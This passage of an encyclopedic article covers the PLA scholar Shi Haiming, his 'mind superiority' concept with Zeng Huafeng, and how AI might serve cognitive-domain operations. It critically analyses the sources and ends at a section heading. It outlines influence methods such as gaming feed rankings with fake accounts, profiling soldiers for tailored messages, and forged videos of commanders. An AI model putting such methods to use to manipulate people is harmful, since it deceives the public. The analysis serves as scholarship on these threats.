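# Shi Haiming on artificial intelligence, intelligentized warfare and cognitive-domain operations

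## Who Shi Haiming is and what he has written

Shi Haiming (石海明) is a Chinese military scholar who writes about how new technology changes war. He works at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. He and a senior colleague there, Zeng Huafeng (曾华锋), developed the idea of "mind superiority" (制脑权, *zhinaoquan*). The term, an analogy with air or sea superiority, means an advantage in shaping how an adversary thinks. In 2019 he and Jia Zhenzhen (贾珍珍) published a book on how artificial intelligence will change warfare.

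Shi's work with Zeng has drawn the most attention abroad. In *Cognitive Domain Operations*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019) names the two as the first in the PLA to point out, at least to a wide audience, that the internet could sway a whole nation's opinion. Lu Jixuan had already published a book on war in the cognitive domain in 2012. Beauchamp-Mustafaga had no access to Lu's book, but notes that PLA articles cite it less often than Zeng and Shi's.

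### Posts and co-authors

Foreign accounts of Shi's career give only a few job titles. Tsuchiya (2015), in *Neuro Security*, lists him as a lecturer in 2014 at an NUDT research centre on defence technology and social development. Zeng was then a professor and the dean of the university's School of Humanities and Social Sciences. An undated press digest, China Policy's *military AI key to future wars*, describes Shi as an associate professor at NUDT and vice director of the Youth Works Committee of the Chinese Institute of Command and Control, a professional society for specialists in command systems. The digest mentions a national AI road map. If this is the State Council's plan of July 2017, the digest appeared after that plan, and Shi was promoted from lecturer some time between 2014 and the digest's publication.

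These posts and the titles of his papers suggest that Shi is a scholar of technology and society rather than an engineer. His titles concern media, national security strategy and the character of war, while other NUDT researchers write about technical methods of influence, such as ways to measure a target's psychological state or plant subliminal messages. None of his known posts is in an operational unit or on a body that drafts PLA strategy.

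Later accounts tend to overlook Shi's contributions because he so often wrote as the junior partner. Darbey (2024), in *China and Cognitive Warfare*, credits Zeng alone with coining "national cognitive security" in 2013, a term for protecting a nation's beliefs and values from foreign influence, but Zeng and Shi co-wrote the article that set out the concept that year. Beauchamp-Mustafaga takes the four methods for winning mind superiority from an interview that Zeng gave alone in June 2014, but Tsuchiya summarises an interview from March of that year in which Zeng and Shi presented them together.

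A much-quoted definition of "cognitive space" comes from a 2017 newspaper article by Zhu Xueling and Zeng. Shi did not co-write the article, though it is easy to credit Shi with the definition by mistake.

### The terms Shi's work relies on

PLA theorists sort modern war by the technology that dominates it. Mechanized war relies on engines and on platforms such as tanks, ships and aircraft. In informatized warfare (信息化战争), networks and sensors link those platforms, and the side with the better picture of the battlefield has the advantage. In intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), militaries build AI into weapons, command and decision-making.

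The stages overlap in practice. Chai and Hsieh (2024), two specialists at a Taiwanese defence institute, describe the PLA in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* as pursuing all three kinds of modernization together. They also wrote, in December 2024, that it might change its official guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones.

Shi has written on both sides of this divide. In the March 2014 interview, he and Zeng explicitly discussed *informatized* war, which they divided into a natural space (land, sea, air and outer space), a technological space (the internet) and a cognitive space (the human mind and spirit). The title of his 2019 book with Jia put artificial intelligence at the centre.

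The phrase "cognitive domain" (认知域) comes from the United States. Beauchamp-Mustafaga traces it to a report on network-centric warfare that the US Department of Defense sent to Congress in July 2001. Network-centric warfare was the idea that forces that share information over a network can understand a situation sooner and act faster. Because people still have to make sense of the data and decide what to do, the report listed a cognitive domain alongside the physical and information domains. US doctrine on information operations adopted the term in 2006 and included psychological operations to "influence" an adversary and military deception to "mislead" one.

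Chinese military authors were using the idea by 2005, at first narrowly, to discuss how commanders think and decide in wartime. They did not regard the internet as the main route of attack. Zhu and Zeng's later definition is far wider. It covers the area where "feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs, and values exist", including morale, leadership and public opinion. This takes in both a commander's grasp of the battlefield and a civilian's attachment to national history.

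"Cognitive domain operations" (认知域作战) are military operations in this area, and their goal is mind superiority. *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴*, a study by Naganuma (長沼) from a Japanese defence institute, draws on PLA Daily, the armed forces' newspaper, and similar writing to define them as a contest over consciousness and thought, in peace as well as war. One side selects, processes and transmits information to affect judgement, change perceptions and win people over, and so turns events in its favour.

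Translators also render 制脑权, the Chinese term for mind superiority, as "brain control" or "brain supremacy". Some PLA authors use it instead to mean joining human brains to machines. The term predates Zeng and Shi's work. Tsuchiya traces it to a 2000 book by Zheng Youlin, who used it to mean dominance in financial markets.

An older PLA concept, the "three warfares" (三战), covers some of the same subjects. Psychological warfare tries to influence an adversary's will and decisions. Public opinion warfare uses the media to shape what audiences believe, and legal warfare uses law to make one side's conduct look legitimate and the other's illegitimate. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, included all three in its revised Political Work Regulations in December 2003 (Wang 2008, *China's "Public Opinion War"*). Political work is the Communist Party's system for securing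 loyalty and morale in the ranks, and Tsuchiya observes that the three warfares were originally aimed mainly at the troops and the Chinese public. He interprets mind superiority as a development of the three warfares that uses the methods of domestic political work against other countries.

### The texts

The table lists the writings and statements that other authors attribute to Shi by name. The entry for the 2019 book comes from Kania (2021), *Artificial intelligence in China's revolution in military affairs*.

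| Date | Text | Authors, in order | Venue and kind of venue | Known through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | *From Physical War to Psychological War* | Zeng, Shi | Book, publisher not recorded | Tsuchiya, short summary |
| July 2011 | "The Communication of Military Technology: Visual Image, Cognition and War" | Shi, Zeng | *Journal of Changsha University of Science and Technology (Social Science)*, a civilian university journal | Beauchamp-Mustafaga, citation |
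| 2012 | Article, title not recorded | Zeng, Shi, perhaps others | Not recorded | Tsuchiya, passing mention |
| May 2013 | "On National Cognitive Space Security Strategy" | Zeng, Shi | *Theoretical Studies on PLA Political Work*, a military journal | Beauchamp-Mustafaga, citation and short summary |
| 31 December 2013 | "Seizing 'Mind Superiority' in Future War" | Zeng, Shi | PLA Daily, the military newspaper | Tsuchiya, citation |
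| January 2014 | *Mind Superiority* (with a subtitle on how wars are fought and nations kept secure in an age of global media) | Zeng, Shi | Book, Academy of Military Science Press (Tsuchiya has PLA Press) | Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Tsuchiya, citations and short summaries |
| 19 February 2014 | "Watching the Contest for 'Mind Superiority'" | Zeng, Shi | PLA Daily | Tsuchiya, citation and one point of the argument |
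| 27 March 2014 | Interview on mind superiority | Zeng and Shi | People's Daily Online, the website of the Party's newspaper | Tsuchiya, long summary |
| 2019 | *Artificial Intelligence Disrupts Future Warfare* | Shi, Jia | Book, People's Press, a civilian state publisher | Kania, citation |
| Undated, probably after July 2017 | Remarks on military AI | Shi | Press, outlet not recorded | China Policy, summary |

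Every row relies on another writer's citation or summary rather than a direct reading of Shi's Chinese text. These range from Tsuchiya's point-by-point summary of the March 2014 interview, which runs to several pages, to a single line for the 2019 book in Kania's bibliography. The 2007 book is the least certain entry because its only source is one sentence that attributes it to Shi and names no publisher. The list is surely incomplete, especially after 2019, because it includes only works that foreign analysts cited.

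The order of names is weak evidence of who led the work. Shi is listed first on the 2011 article, which according to Beauchamp-Mustafaga is the earliest in which the two men used their new terminology. Zeng is listed first on the 2013 and 2014 texts that made the idea known. Shi may have had the idea first and Zeng may have built the theory, but the change in order could equally reflect Zeng's position as dean. The 2019 book lists Shi first and does not include Zeng, so it is better evidence of Shi's own views on AI than anything from the earlier partnership, though Jia shares responsibility for it.

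The China Policy digest mixes Shi's press remarks with material from other sources. His remarks are brief. He says AI will dominate the effort to make the military "smart" and, as a cluster of technologies, will upgrade the whole military chain. The digest's longer passages, on human–machine decision-making and on what China should do about regulation, talent and civil–military cooperation, come from the Party newspaper Study Times and an unnamed expert it quoted.

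### Scholarship and doctrine

Doctrine is what the PLA has formally adopted and expects its forces to follow. The three warfares are doctrine because the Central Military Commission put them in its regulations. Mind superiority has no comparable standing, and a book by two PLA professors does not establish what the PLA intends.

A wide range of material falls between regulations and private opinion, and RAND (2023) offers a workable way to grade it. The study, also by Beauchamp-Mustafaga, judges a Chinese source by its venue, any government funding, and its author's affiliation and demonstrated expertise. For theory, it relies most on the Academy of Military Science's 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* and on PLA teaching texts. It uses writing from NUDT mainly as evidence of applied research. According to RAND, no single source establishes what the PLA thinks, but reading many together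 shows the outlines.

Shi does fairly well on affiliation and expertise by those tests, but funding is unknown. The venues are mixed. A local university's social science journal carries little weight, a military journal on political work carries more, and PLA Daily reaches the whole force but prints many essays that argue for a position. None of the listed articles is known to have appeared in the journals RAND found most useful, including *China Military Science* and *National Defense Technology*.

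The imprint on the 2014 book is Shi's strongest-looking credential, but it is weak evidence that the book is an official text. A book from the Academy of Military Science's press can look official because the academy is traditionally responsible for PLA strategy and doctrine, as Kania (2020) explains in *Minds at War*. Darbey comes close to reading it that way, writing that the academy published a book about the PLA's strategy for cognitive warfare. But a press also publishes authors from outside its parent body, and Zeng and Shi worked at NUDT. Tsuchiya also names a different publisher.

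The wider concept has not become settled doctrine either. China's 2019 defence white paper mentioned intelligentized warfare but, as Naganuma points out, not cognitive domain operations. Beauchamp-Mustafaga's testimony to a US congressional commission, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024), described a group of PLA researchers who see the cognitive domain as the new focus of war, but added that this was "not yet the official PLA view". The 2020 edition of the *Science of Military Strategy* from the PLA's National Defense University lists a different set of new domains: space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence. Outside China, Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025) finds no common understanding of cognitive warfare and no agreement that a cognitive domain exists.

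Even so, Shi's work belongs to an established area of PLA research. By 2019 researchers at a range of PLA institutions had taken up cognitive domain operations, including some at Base 311, the PLA's only known operational unit for psychological warfare. By 2024 Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged cognitive domain operations to be the PLA's most prominent concept for online influence operations. The PLA's official dictionary of military terms does not define "cognitive warfare" or related terms, but it dates from 2011, before they became popular, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga expects later editions to include them.

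## Mind superiority: the argument before AI

PLA theorists traditionally hold that victory requires three "superiorities": at sea, in the air and in information. Mind superiority extends this idea to human thought. Tsuchiya infers from this analogy that a side has mind superiority when it holds the advantage in cognitive space and can operate there without serious interference from the enemy. Beauchamp-Mustafaga describes a more ambitious goal, to "shape or even control" how the enemy thinks and decides.

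The difference matters because air superiority is relative. It lets one side fly most of its missions freely, though enemy aircraft may still get through. Controlling what a whole population believes would be a much bigger achievement, and neither definition includes a test for whether a side has done it.

### Related terms

Information superiority means having better data and sharing it faster, whereas mind superiority concerns what people conclude from the data. A general with excellent reconnaissance might still surrender if convinced that the troops would not fight. Zhao Guohong made a similar distinction in a 2021 article in a Chinese journal on command and control, part of which RAND translates. Zhao wrote that accurate collection and quick sharing produce information superiority, while accurate judgement and sound decisions produce "decision superiority".

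"Intelligence control" (制智权, *zhizhiquan*) is harder to separate from mind superiority. Kania finds that PLA authors treat the two as related and sometimes as synonyms, and RAND considers the difference unclear. Some authors use 制智权 to mean an advantage in machine intelligence, built on data, computing power and algorithms.

The brain–machine meaning of 制脑权 covers controlling machines with brain signals and improving AI by modelling the brain. That research is meant to strengthen a military's own people and weapons, while Zeng and Shi were mainly interested in influencing others. But in their joint interview of March 2014, they also mentioned the film *Avatar*, in which a soldier controls a distant body through a brain link, as a picture of future war, and urged close attention to American research on such links.

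### The argument, step by step

The March 2014 interview, as Tsuchiya summarises it, gives the fullest account of the argument. Zeng and Shi started from the limits of what their 2007 book called "physical war", fought with weapons based mainly on physics. Nuclear weapons had created the risk that a state would destroy itself along with its enemy. By their figures, the cost of killing one enemy soldier had also risen from $3,000 in Napoleon's time to $6 million in the 1991 Gulf War. Cost per death is a poor measure of a war fought to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, but their wider point was that states needed a safer and cheaper way to win.

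They argued that will and judgement decide wars, and that since the Gulf War states had fought under tight limits, mainly for political and psychological ends. During that war, US forces held more than 70 press conferences and showed footage of guided bombs hitting buildings. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States used weapons tests and exercises to frighten the Iraqis, then fired over 300 cruise missiles, which broke the Iraqis' will to resist. Their examples support the idea that morale matters, but are weaker evidence for "winning without fighting", the ancient Chinese ideal they invoked, because in both wars the psychological effect depended on heavy bombing.

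Zeng and Shi described cognitive space as borderless because a state can tell when a foreign aircraft enters its airspace but has no similar boundary for ideas. Anyone can use the internet to collect and publish information, and governments struggle to control it or to sort the useful from the harmful. Media can also build up an image without the audience noticing. In their PLA Daily article of February 2014, they cited Hollywood, the NBA and *Saving Private Ryan*, which they believed had shaped how foreign publics think of America and its soldiers.

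They then argued that China was already under attack. Wars between armies end because people and supplies run out, but a contest over ideology can last for decades. Zeng and Shi believed that the West had used cultural exchange to spread its values in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, and was now doing the same in China through visitor programmes, Fulbright exchanges and foundation grants for students. They also accused the United States of "cultural hegemonism" and of dominating the internet. Much of their argument depends on this claim of an ongoing attack, which treats ordinary exchange and deliberate subversion as the same activity.

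If all this is right, a state must defend its people's beliefs as it defends its territory. This is the "national cognitive security" (国家认知空间安全) of their 2013 article. Darbey lists five measures that Zeng proposed:

- strengthen ideals and hold to China's ideological position
- guard against "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own
- seek a national cultural identity amid the collision with Western culture
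- take part in the global governance of cyberspace and build a network security system
- organise research on cognitive defence and the technologies it needs

Darbey credits the list to Zeng alone, but the joint interview contains similar advice on culture, cyberspace and technology. The measures protect the Party's authority as much as the country, and the two are hard to separate in PLA thinking. Gershaneck (2026) goes further in *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, describing the Party's cognitive warfare as primarily a way to keep its rule uncontested. The security concept has since spread beyond the military. *Theoretical Elucidation of Cognition Security*, a 2024 Chinese journal article, classes cognitive security as a new form of non-traditional security.

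### From defence to attack

The idea took shape while Chinese leaders were worried about "color revolutions", the mass protests that brought down governments in several former Soviet republics in the 2000s. RAND identifies the 2009 protests in Iran, which observers linked to social media, as the key moment for the PLA. The Arab Spring then strengthened the belief that Washington was using the internet to overthrow authoritarian governments. These events are the background to Zeng and Shi's work, but their cases in the March interview were the Soviet collapse and the Ukraine crisis of early 2014. Two other PLA authors, Lan Zhouda and Ma Jianguang, applied mind superiority to the color revolutions in 2015.

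Mind superiority could be read as an offensive concept from the start. The title of Zeng and Shi's December 2013 article referred to "seizing" it, and in the interview they described taking it from an opponent without sending troops into battle as the highest form of informatized war. But most of their examples were things they thought the West was doing to other countries, and most of their advice was about protecting China.

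Zhu Xueling and Zeng, writing without Shi, were more explicit in October 2017. They proposed using "information and popular spiritual and cultural products as weapons" to change an opponent's ideology, values and even social system. The targets ranged from individuals to people around the world. Beauchamp-Mustafaga dates the wider shift to the same period, when authors in two military journals, in 2016 and 2019, extended the concept to enemy populations in peacetime. Defensive thinking led easily to offensive thinking, because anyone who believes that foreign powers can bring down a government this way has a reason to want the same ability.

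### The four tactics

Zeng named four tactics for winning mind superiority in his PLA Daily interview of 16 June 2014. Most of the known detail comes from the joint interview that March.

*Manipulating perception* means spreading narratives that change what people feel and want, and through that what they do. Zeng and Shi took six tools for this from the American futurist Alvin Toffler:

- accuse the enemy of atrocities
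- exaggerate what is at stake
- demonise the enemy
- insist that anyone who is not a supporter is an opponent
- claim God's approval
- discredit the other side's propaganda

Their example was Ukraine, where they said Western states had steered public opinion from the first street protests to the change of government.

*Cutting off historical memory* separates people from their country's past, which weakens their attachment to the country and leaves them open to new values. The authors' example was Chinese television dramas about the war against Japan, which they criticized for giving resistance fighters superhuman powers and so hiding how terrible the war had been. They blamed the pursuit of entertainment and profit rather than a foreign power.

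*Changing patterns of thinking* works through elites. Zeng and Shi thought that ordinary people follow the values of prominent figures, particularly in the West, so an attacker who plants a "virus program" in the minds of a few experts can mislead a whole society. They explained the Soviet collapse this way.

*Deconstructing symbols* means mocking the heroes, monuments, ceremonies and even clothes that hold a nation together, until people lose their sense of who they are. The defence is to honour these symbols. The authors approved of Xi Jinping's choice of a Chinese-style suit for a visit to France and of China's new memorial day for the Nanjing Massacre.

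The list is a poor operational guide because it mixes methods of attack with complaints about Chinese culture. It also has no order of steps, no estimate of how long each tactic takes and no way to check whether a tactic has worked.

### The Soviet collapse as a test

Zeng and Shi cited the Soviet collapse in both the interview and the 2014 book. In passages of the book that RAND translated, they attributed it to a "special war" that the United States had "carefully planned, arranged, and launched", and said that a long ideological attack had left the Soviet people in "deep nihilism". In the interview, they said the West had influenced Soviet economists, who filled the media with articles in favour of a market economy. The public then gave up on its own system and culture, they said, and the state fell apart.

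The Soviet collapse fits the premise about will quite well. In 1991 the Soviet Union still had a huge army and thousands of nuclear weapons, but these did not save it once people had stopped believing in the system. The collapse doesn't support the premise about the internet, which hardly any Soviet citizens could use. It is also weak evidence that a foreign power directed events. Showing that would take evidence of a plan and of its effects, and the passages RAND quotes only assert both.

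Domestic grievances explain the Soviet collapse better. Soviet economists had debated market-style reforms since the 1960s, and by the 1980s they could see the shortages and slow growth for themselves. They could publish freely because Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had relaxed censorship. Nationalists in the Baltic republics and elsewhere wanted independence from Moscow, which had little to do with economists' articles. Tsuchiya makes this objection more generally, arguing that the concept of mind superiority typically blames the West, and above all American ideas, for China's own problems.

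People also judge messages by what they already believe. HSToday's *Cognitive Domain Operations and the Limits of 'Mind Superiority'* draws on its author's years in government, where two equally intelligent people could read the same briefing and completely disagree. Soviet readers who queued for food already had reason to find the economists persuasive.

A possible reply draws on Zeng and Shi's account of Ukraine, where they said Western countries had used the internet, the media and politicians' statements to attack the government over its policy failings. On this view, the grievances are real and foreign influence makes them more dangerous. That is plausible for the Soviet Union too, since Western stations did broadcast to Soviet listeners.

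But this weaker claim no longer explains why the Soviet Union fell and China did not, since the authors believed China was facing the same kind of pressure. They could answer that the contest lasts for decades and China's is not over, but then no outcome would count against the theory. RAND observes that each new uprising against an authoritarian government has reinforced Beijing's belief in a foreign threat. If influence works mainly on real grievances, as the weaker claim implies, a government can protect itself by dealing with them, which none of Zeng's five measures does.

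### Who came first

Beauchamp-Mustafaga claims that Zeng and Shi came first only among works that reached a wide audience. The limit is necessary because Chi Yannian had already warned of "cyber subversion" in an August 2009 China Defense News article on the Iranian protests.

PLA interest in the cognitive domain goes back further. Beauchamp-Mustafaga starts with a 2005 paper by Zhao Liang and Luo Xueshan on collaboration in network-centric warfare. Naganuma found a PLA Daily article from August 2003, by Chen Bingyan, that divided cognitive superiority into perception, knowledge, psychology and decision-making. In 2010 and 2011, researchers at NUDT itself studied how to manipulate video and proposed imitating enemy leaders' voices to mislead decision-makers. All this work focused more on commanders and battlefields than on the beliefs of a nation.

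Lu Jixuan has the strongest rival claim. By 2023 RAND had concluded that Lu appeared to have coined the concept of "cognitive domain operations" in a 2012 book on the subject, and that Zeng and others had borrowed it. Lu may well have been the first to use that phrase, but Zeng and Shi had published an article on "visual image, cognition and war" in July 2011, so its ideas cannot have come from Lu's book.

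They did borrow from others. In 2012 they cited *Mind Wars*, a book on brain science and the military by the American bioethicist Jonathan Moreno, and Tsuchiya sees its strong influence on their work. Their division of war into natural, technological and cognitive spaces also resembles the natural, social and technological spaces in *Unrestricted Warfare*, a 1999 book by two PLA officers, Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui.

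Even the well-known 2017 definition of cognitive space has American roots. A 2005 US Defense Department document quoted by Naganuma listed almost the same factors, from leadership and morale to situational awareness, lacking only public opinion, which US doctrine added in 2006. The 2005 document put culture, values and beliefs in a separate "social domain". Zeng had moved beliefs and values into cognitive space by his June 2014 interview, and he and Shi had already treated a nation's values as a battlefield in their book that January. This merger of a military theory about commanders' decisions with the Party's concern for public loyalty has a better claim to originality than any of the terms.

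## How Shi connects AI to the contest over perception

In the texts that made Zeng and Shi known, the tools for shaping minds are films, news media, exchange programmes and the open internet. Artificial intelligence came into Shi's work later, and the record of his views on it consists of only two statements in the press and the 2019 book with Jia Zhenzhen. Neither press statement mentions public opinion, beliefs or mind superiority.

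### The press remarks

According to China Policy, Shi said that AI will dominate the drive to make the military "smart" and that this cluster of technologies will upgrade the whole military chain. "Smart" is probably a translation of 智能化, which most analysts render as "intelligentized" because the official English version of China's 2015 defence white paper did. If so, the first remark is close to a truism in Chinese, since the term for artificial intelligence (人工智能) also contains 智能. It still has some content because Shi put the technology first, whereas China Military Online, quoted in the same digest, held that military progress also depends on a different mindset and on how people handle information and think about working with machines.

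The military chain in Shi's remark presumably runs from reconnaissance through command to strike and supply, and "cluster" suggests many techniques rather than one decisive weapon. Shi did not name the techniques or say which part of the chain would benefit most.

The original interview or article has not been found, so it can only be dated from the digest, which mentions a three-year action plan as well as the AI road map. China's industry ministry issued a three-year AI plan in December 2017 for 2018 to 2020. If this is the plan mentioned in the digest, Shi probably spoke in those years, close to the publication of his book. The dating is uncertain because the reference could also be to an earlier three-year AI plan from May 2016.

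The more dramatic claims in the digest come from Study Times. Its unnamed expert expected intelligent technologies to profoundly change the theory, operations and organisation of war, and urged China to "overtake on the bend", as a car passes another on the inside of a corner. The newspaper also predicted that linked systems would fight each other and that intelligent weapons would become the main force. The digest's one reference to "cognitive abilities" comes from China Military Online and seems to concern the PLA's own people.

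### The 2019 book

*Artificial Intelligence Disrupts Future Warfare* should be the best evidence of Shi's views, but its thesis, chapters and examples remain unknown because no table of contents, publisher's description, excerpt or review has been found. Kania lists it beside a book by Wu Mingxi without describing either book's argument.

The title does point to one side of a debate among PLA authors at the time. Iida Masafumi (2020), in *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト*, surveyed their writing on AI and found them divided over whether intelligentized war breaks with informatized war or continues it. Li Minghai, of the PLA's National Defense University, expected a break. He argued that people in each age fight the way they produce goods, with spears in the age of farming and tanks in the age of industry, and that AI would bring a change just as "disruptive" (颠覆性). Shi and Jia's title uses the same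 Chinese word, 颠覆 ("overturn"). Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the army's infantry academy, called intelligentized war the highest form of informatized war. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, thought the answer depended on how far AI develops.

This debate matters for mind superiority because Zeng and Shi had tied the idea to *informatized* war. Their theory carries over, with better tools, if intelligentized war continues the informatized kind, but it needs a new defence if AI overturns war. Shi's press remark about an "upgrade" fits the first view better than his book's title does, but neither word is strong evidence, partly because publishers choose titles to sell books.

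Shi's general claim that AI will transform war is not unusual. Iida found no PLA author who expected AI's military impact to be small.

### Two meanings of "cognitive"

PLA authors write about AI and cognition in two senses that are easy to confuse. Sometimes they mean that AI helps their own commanders perceive and decide faster, and sometimes that it changes what adversaries and foreign publics believe.

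Zhou Guohui, Liu Wenshu and Zhang Jian focus on how AI can help their own commanders in *浅议军事指挥决策智能化融入*, an undated essay on military command. They call AI the battlefield's "all-source analyst". It combines data from many sensors, looks for patterns, generates and ranks plans, and tests a plan in simulation before anyone acts on it. Eastwood (2019), in *A Smarter Battlefield?*, describes PLA theorists who similarly hope that better awareness among their own troops will bring a cognitive advantage and reduce the fog of war. Kania also expects future battlefields to make heavier cognitive demands on commanders.

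A single author can use both senses. In February 2019 Dong Jianmin argued in a Chinese defence newspaper that human brains and senses cannot keep up with battlefield data, so commanders who rely only on themselves will decide too late. In June he wrote in the same paper about "cognitive war", in which one side influences the enemy's thinking and even controls its command centre through computer code. Li Yi, in the People's Daily in January 2020, added cultural communication and the steering of public opinion, but the core aim he described was still to weaken enemy commanders' will and their ability to decide.

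An AI system's success at picturing the battlefield is poor evidence that it can change a foreign public's mind. A commander wants the system to work, while a foreign public has no wish to cooperate. Staff can also check the system's picture against where the tanks turn out to be, but nobody has an equally clear way to check whether a public has changed its mind, or why.

Deception connects AI to the contest over perception. Iida cites PLA authors who worried that an AI system might misjudge a situation because the enemy had fed it false information. An army that relies on AI to assess a situation can therefore be misled through it. This would influence an adversary's decisions, but it affects sensor data and a few officers. It gives no reason to think that a nation's values would change.

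Shi's known texts do not bring AI and public belief together:

- His articles, interview and book with Zeng in 2013 and 2014 are about the beliefs of adversaries and publics, but the known summaries give AI no role.
- His press remarks are about AI. They imply help for the PLA's own commanders, since any military chain includes reconnaissance and command, but he did not spell this out.
- The 2019 book could make either claim or both.

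### Li Minghai and Wu Mingxi

In a January 2019 PLA Daily essay, Li Minghai explained more fully how AI would help win wars. Iida dates the essay to 15 January, and The Washington Times (2019) to 19 January. Li wrote that the emphasis in war would shift from "systems confrontation" to "algorithms competition".

The algorithms that Iida describes in the essay help commanders make decisions, although that phrase could suggest a struggle over social media feeds. Machines would process large amounts of data, while people would keep making the high-level decisions that call for creativity. A "cloud brain" would link scattered units, direct them and rebuild its network after a cyberattack. If neural networks advanced far enough, AI might eventually make strategic decisions without humans. Other slogans about algorithms had a similar focus. In 2018, Li Fenglei and colleagues at a state aerospace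 company listed "victory by algorithm" as a feature of war between unmanned systems.

Unlike Shi in his press remarks, Li Minghai therefore describes a mechanism, but it is one for improving decisions on one's own side. In another 2019 article, Li included the cognitive domain among the places where intelligentized war happens, but Iida's summary of that article does not explain how AI would change beliefs there.

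Wu Mingxi's book came out in Chinese in 2020, a year after Shi and Jia's. According to its publisher, the English edition, *Intelligent wars*, offers theoretical frameworks and criteria for evaluating military AI. Most of the advertised cases concern finding and killing people, such as the tracking of Osama bin Laden, the strike on the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani and the drone war in Nagorno-Karabakh. Another case, "the war between social media groups", is closer to a contest over public belief than anything Shi is known to have said about AI. Some of the cases date from the last months of 2020, so the English edition may contain material not in the original.

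### Three means of influence

AI could affect people's beliefs in at least three ways: by selecting what they see, profiling them, and generating text, sound and video. No statement by Shi on any of these has been found. The closest passages in his work with Zeng are about older media.

Social networks, search engines and video apps hold far more material than anyone can look at, so a ranking algorithm selects what each user sees. It scores each item, often by predicting whether the user will click, watch or share it, and shows the items with the highest scores. The platform's owner can change the scoring, and an outsider can send it false signals, for instance by using thousands of fake accounts to like one post. Both methods change what people see, which may shift their judgement, because people tend to assume that what they see often is common and to find repeated claims more believable.

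Zeng and Shi's point in March 2014 about media influencing an audience without its noticing comes closest to describing personalised feeds, but their examples that year included Hollywood films, which show every viewer the same thing. A ranking algorithm can show each person something different, and two neighbours may not know that their feeds differ.

Profiling starts with the data people leave behind, such as purchases, locations, contacts and posts. A model learns from people whose traits are already on record, then predicts the traits of others, such as political leanings or money worries. An operator can pick out those who seem most likely to respond and choose a message for each group. Soldiers in debt might see offers of money for deserting, while their families see casualty reports. The method depends on predicting people's traits from their data and their responses from their traits.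 An operator can check the predicted traits against surveys, but checking the predicted responses requires knowing what people would have done without the message.

The closest match in Shi's work is the 2014 tactic of working through elites, which selects targets by their prominence and requires no personal data.

AI can forge a video or voice recording to serve as false evidence, for example of a general ordering a surrender. It can also generate text that lets one operator pose as hundreds of independent people, creating a false impression of agreement. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), in *生成式人工智能对国际安全的影响*, argue that generative AI makes such material fast and cheap to produce. They add that because it removes the limits of human writers, messages can evolve quickly and pollute the supply of information for a long time. Jia Zifang, a lecturer in Beijing, is a different person from Shi's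 co-author Jia Zhenzhen.

Shi and Zeng's July 2011 article has "visual image" and "cognition" in its title, but its stated subject is the communication of military technology. The 2019 book appeared about three years before ChatGPT made generative AI a major topic, so it could have discussed earlier techniques for faking faces and voices, but not the tools Jia and Wang have in mind.

### From AI to mind superiority

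A reader can still build an argument linking Shi's view of AI to the goal he set out with Zeng. The table shows which steps Shi stated and which the reader has to add.

| Step | Claim | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI will upgrade the whole military chain | Shi, in his undated press remarks |
| 2 | Shaping beliefs is part of that chain | The reader, though Zeng and Shi made the mind one of three spaces of war in March 2014 |
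| 3 | AI makes attempts to shape beliefs more effective | The reader |
| 4 | Controlling what people see changes what they believe | Zeng and Shi in 2014, for films, news and the internet; the reader, for AI |
| 5 | Will and judgement decide wars | Zeng and Shi, March 2014 |
| 6 | The side that uses AI gains more from it than its opponent does | The reader |
| 7 | AI can therefore secure mind superiority | The reader |

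Step 2 is less obvious than it looks. Many of the channels in the 2014 account, including film studios, newspapers and student exchanges, are outside any military chain of command, so upgrading the PLA would not extend to them.

Step 3 also does not follow from the first two. AI might make influence cheaper without making it more effective, because audiences have limited time and may leave most of the additional messages unread.

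The argument needs the claim about relative gain in step 6 because superiority means being ahead of the other side. If both sides use AI to spread their own messages and detect the other's, neither may end up ahead. China filters its own internet while its operators can post on foreign platforms. A defender of the argument could cite this real asymmetry, but it comes from censorship and would exist without AI.

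### Seeing and concluding

Step 4 has a logical gap as well, because controlling what people see is different from controlling what they conclude. A conclusion also depends on what someone believed beforehand and how far they trust the source. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, makes this precise:

*odds after seeing the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)*

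Soldiers who see the same video from an attacker can reach different conclusions, depending on what they already believed and how far they trust the video. Suppose the video shows their general ordering a surrender. The first soldier had put the chance of such an order at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks the video is four times as likely to appear if the order is real. The odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31 per cent. The second trusts the video equally but had put the chance at 50 per cent, and ends up at 80 per cent. The third also started at 10 per cent but expects the enemy to release a fake whatever the general has done. This soldier thinks the video is equally likely either way, so the estimate stays at 10 per cent.

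Soldiers' suspicion is a particular problem for generated media. As people learn how easy it is to fake video, they trust all video less, including real video. An attacker could still cause confusion and delay, which may be very useful in battle, but this achieves less than making soldiers believe a specific claim.

Real people do not reason this neatly, and they can only allow for bias they know about. Someone who does not realise a feed is skewed will take it as a fair sample of the world. Over many years, selection could also shape the beliefs people use to judge new evidence. This long-run version is the best answer to the objection, and it fits Zeng and Shi's picture of a decades-long ideological contest. However, it requires an attacker to dominate most of what people see for most of that time, even though people also have relatives, jobs and rival sources of news.

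The strength of the objection depends on what mind superiority means. If it means controlling how an adversary thinks, the argument as it stands fails, because what people see does not determine what they conclude. If it means only gaining an advantage, AI would not need to convince everyone. A small shift might be enough to decide a close election or sway a commander already close to giving up.

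## Whether AI can shape perceptions as claimed

Shi's known remarks on AI are too general to test. Other Chinese authors have described in more detail how software might change what foreign publics believe. Recent experiments on persuasion and the record of Chinese operations against Taiwan give some idea of whether such software would work.

### Chinese proposals from 2018 to 2024

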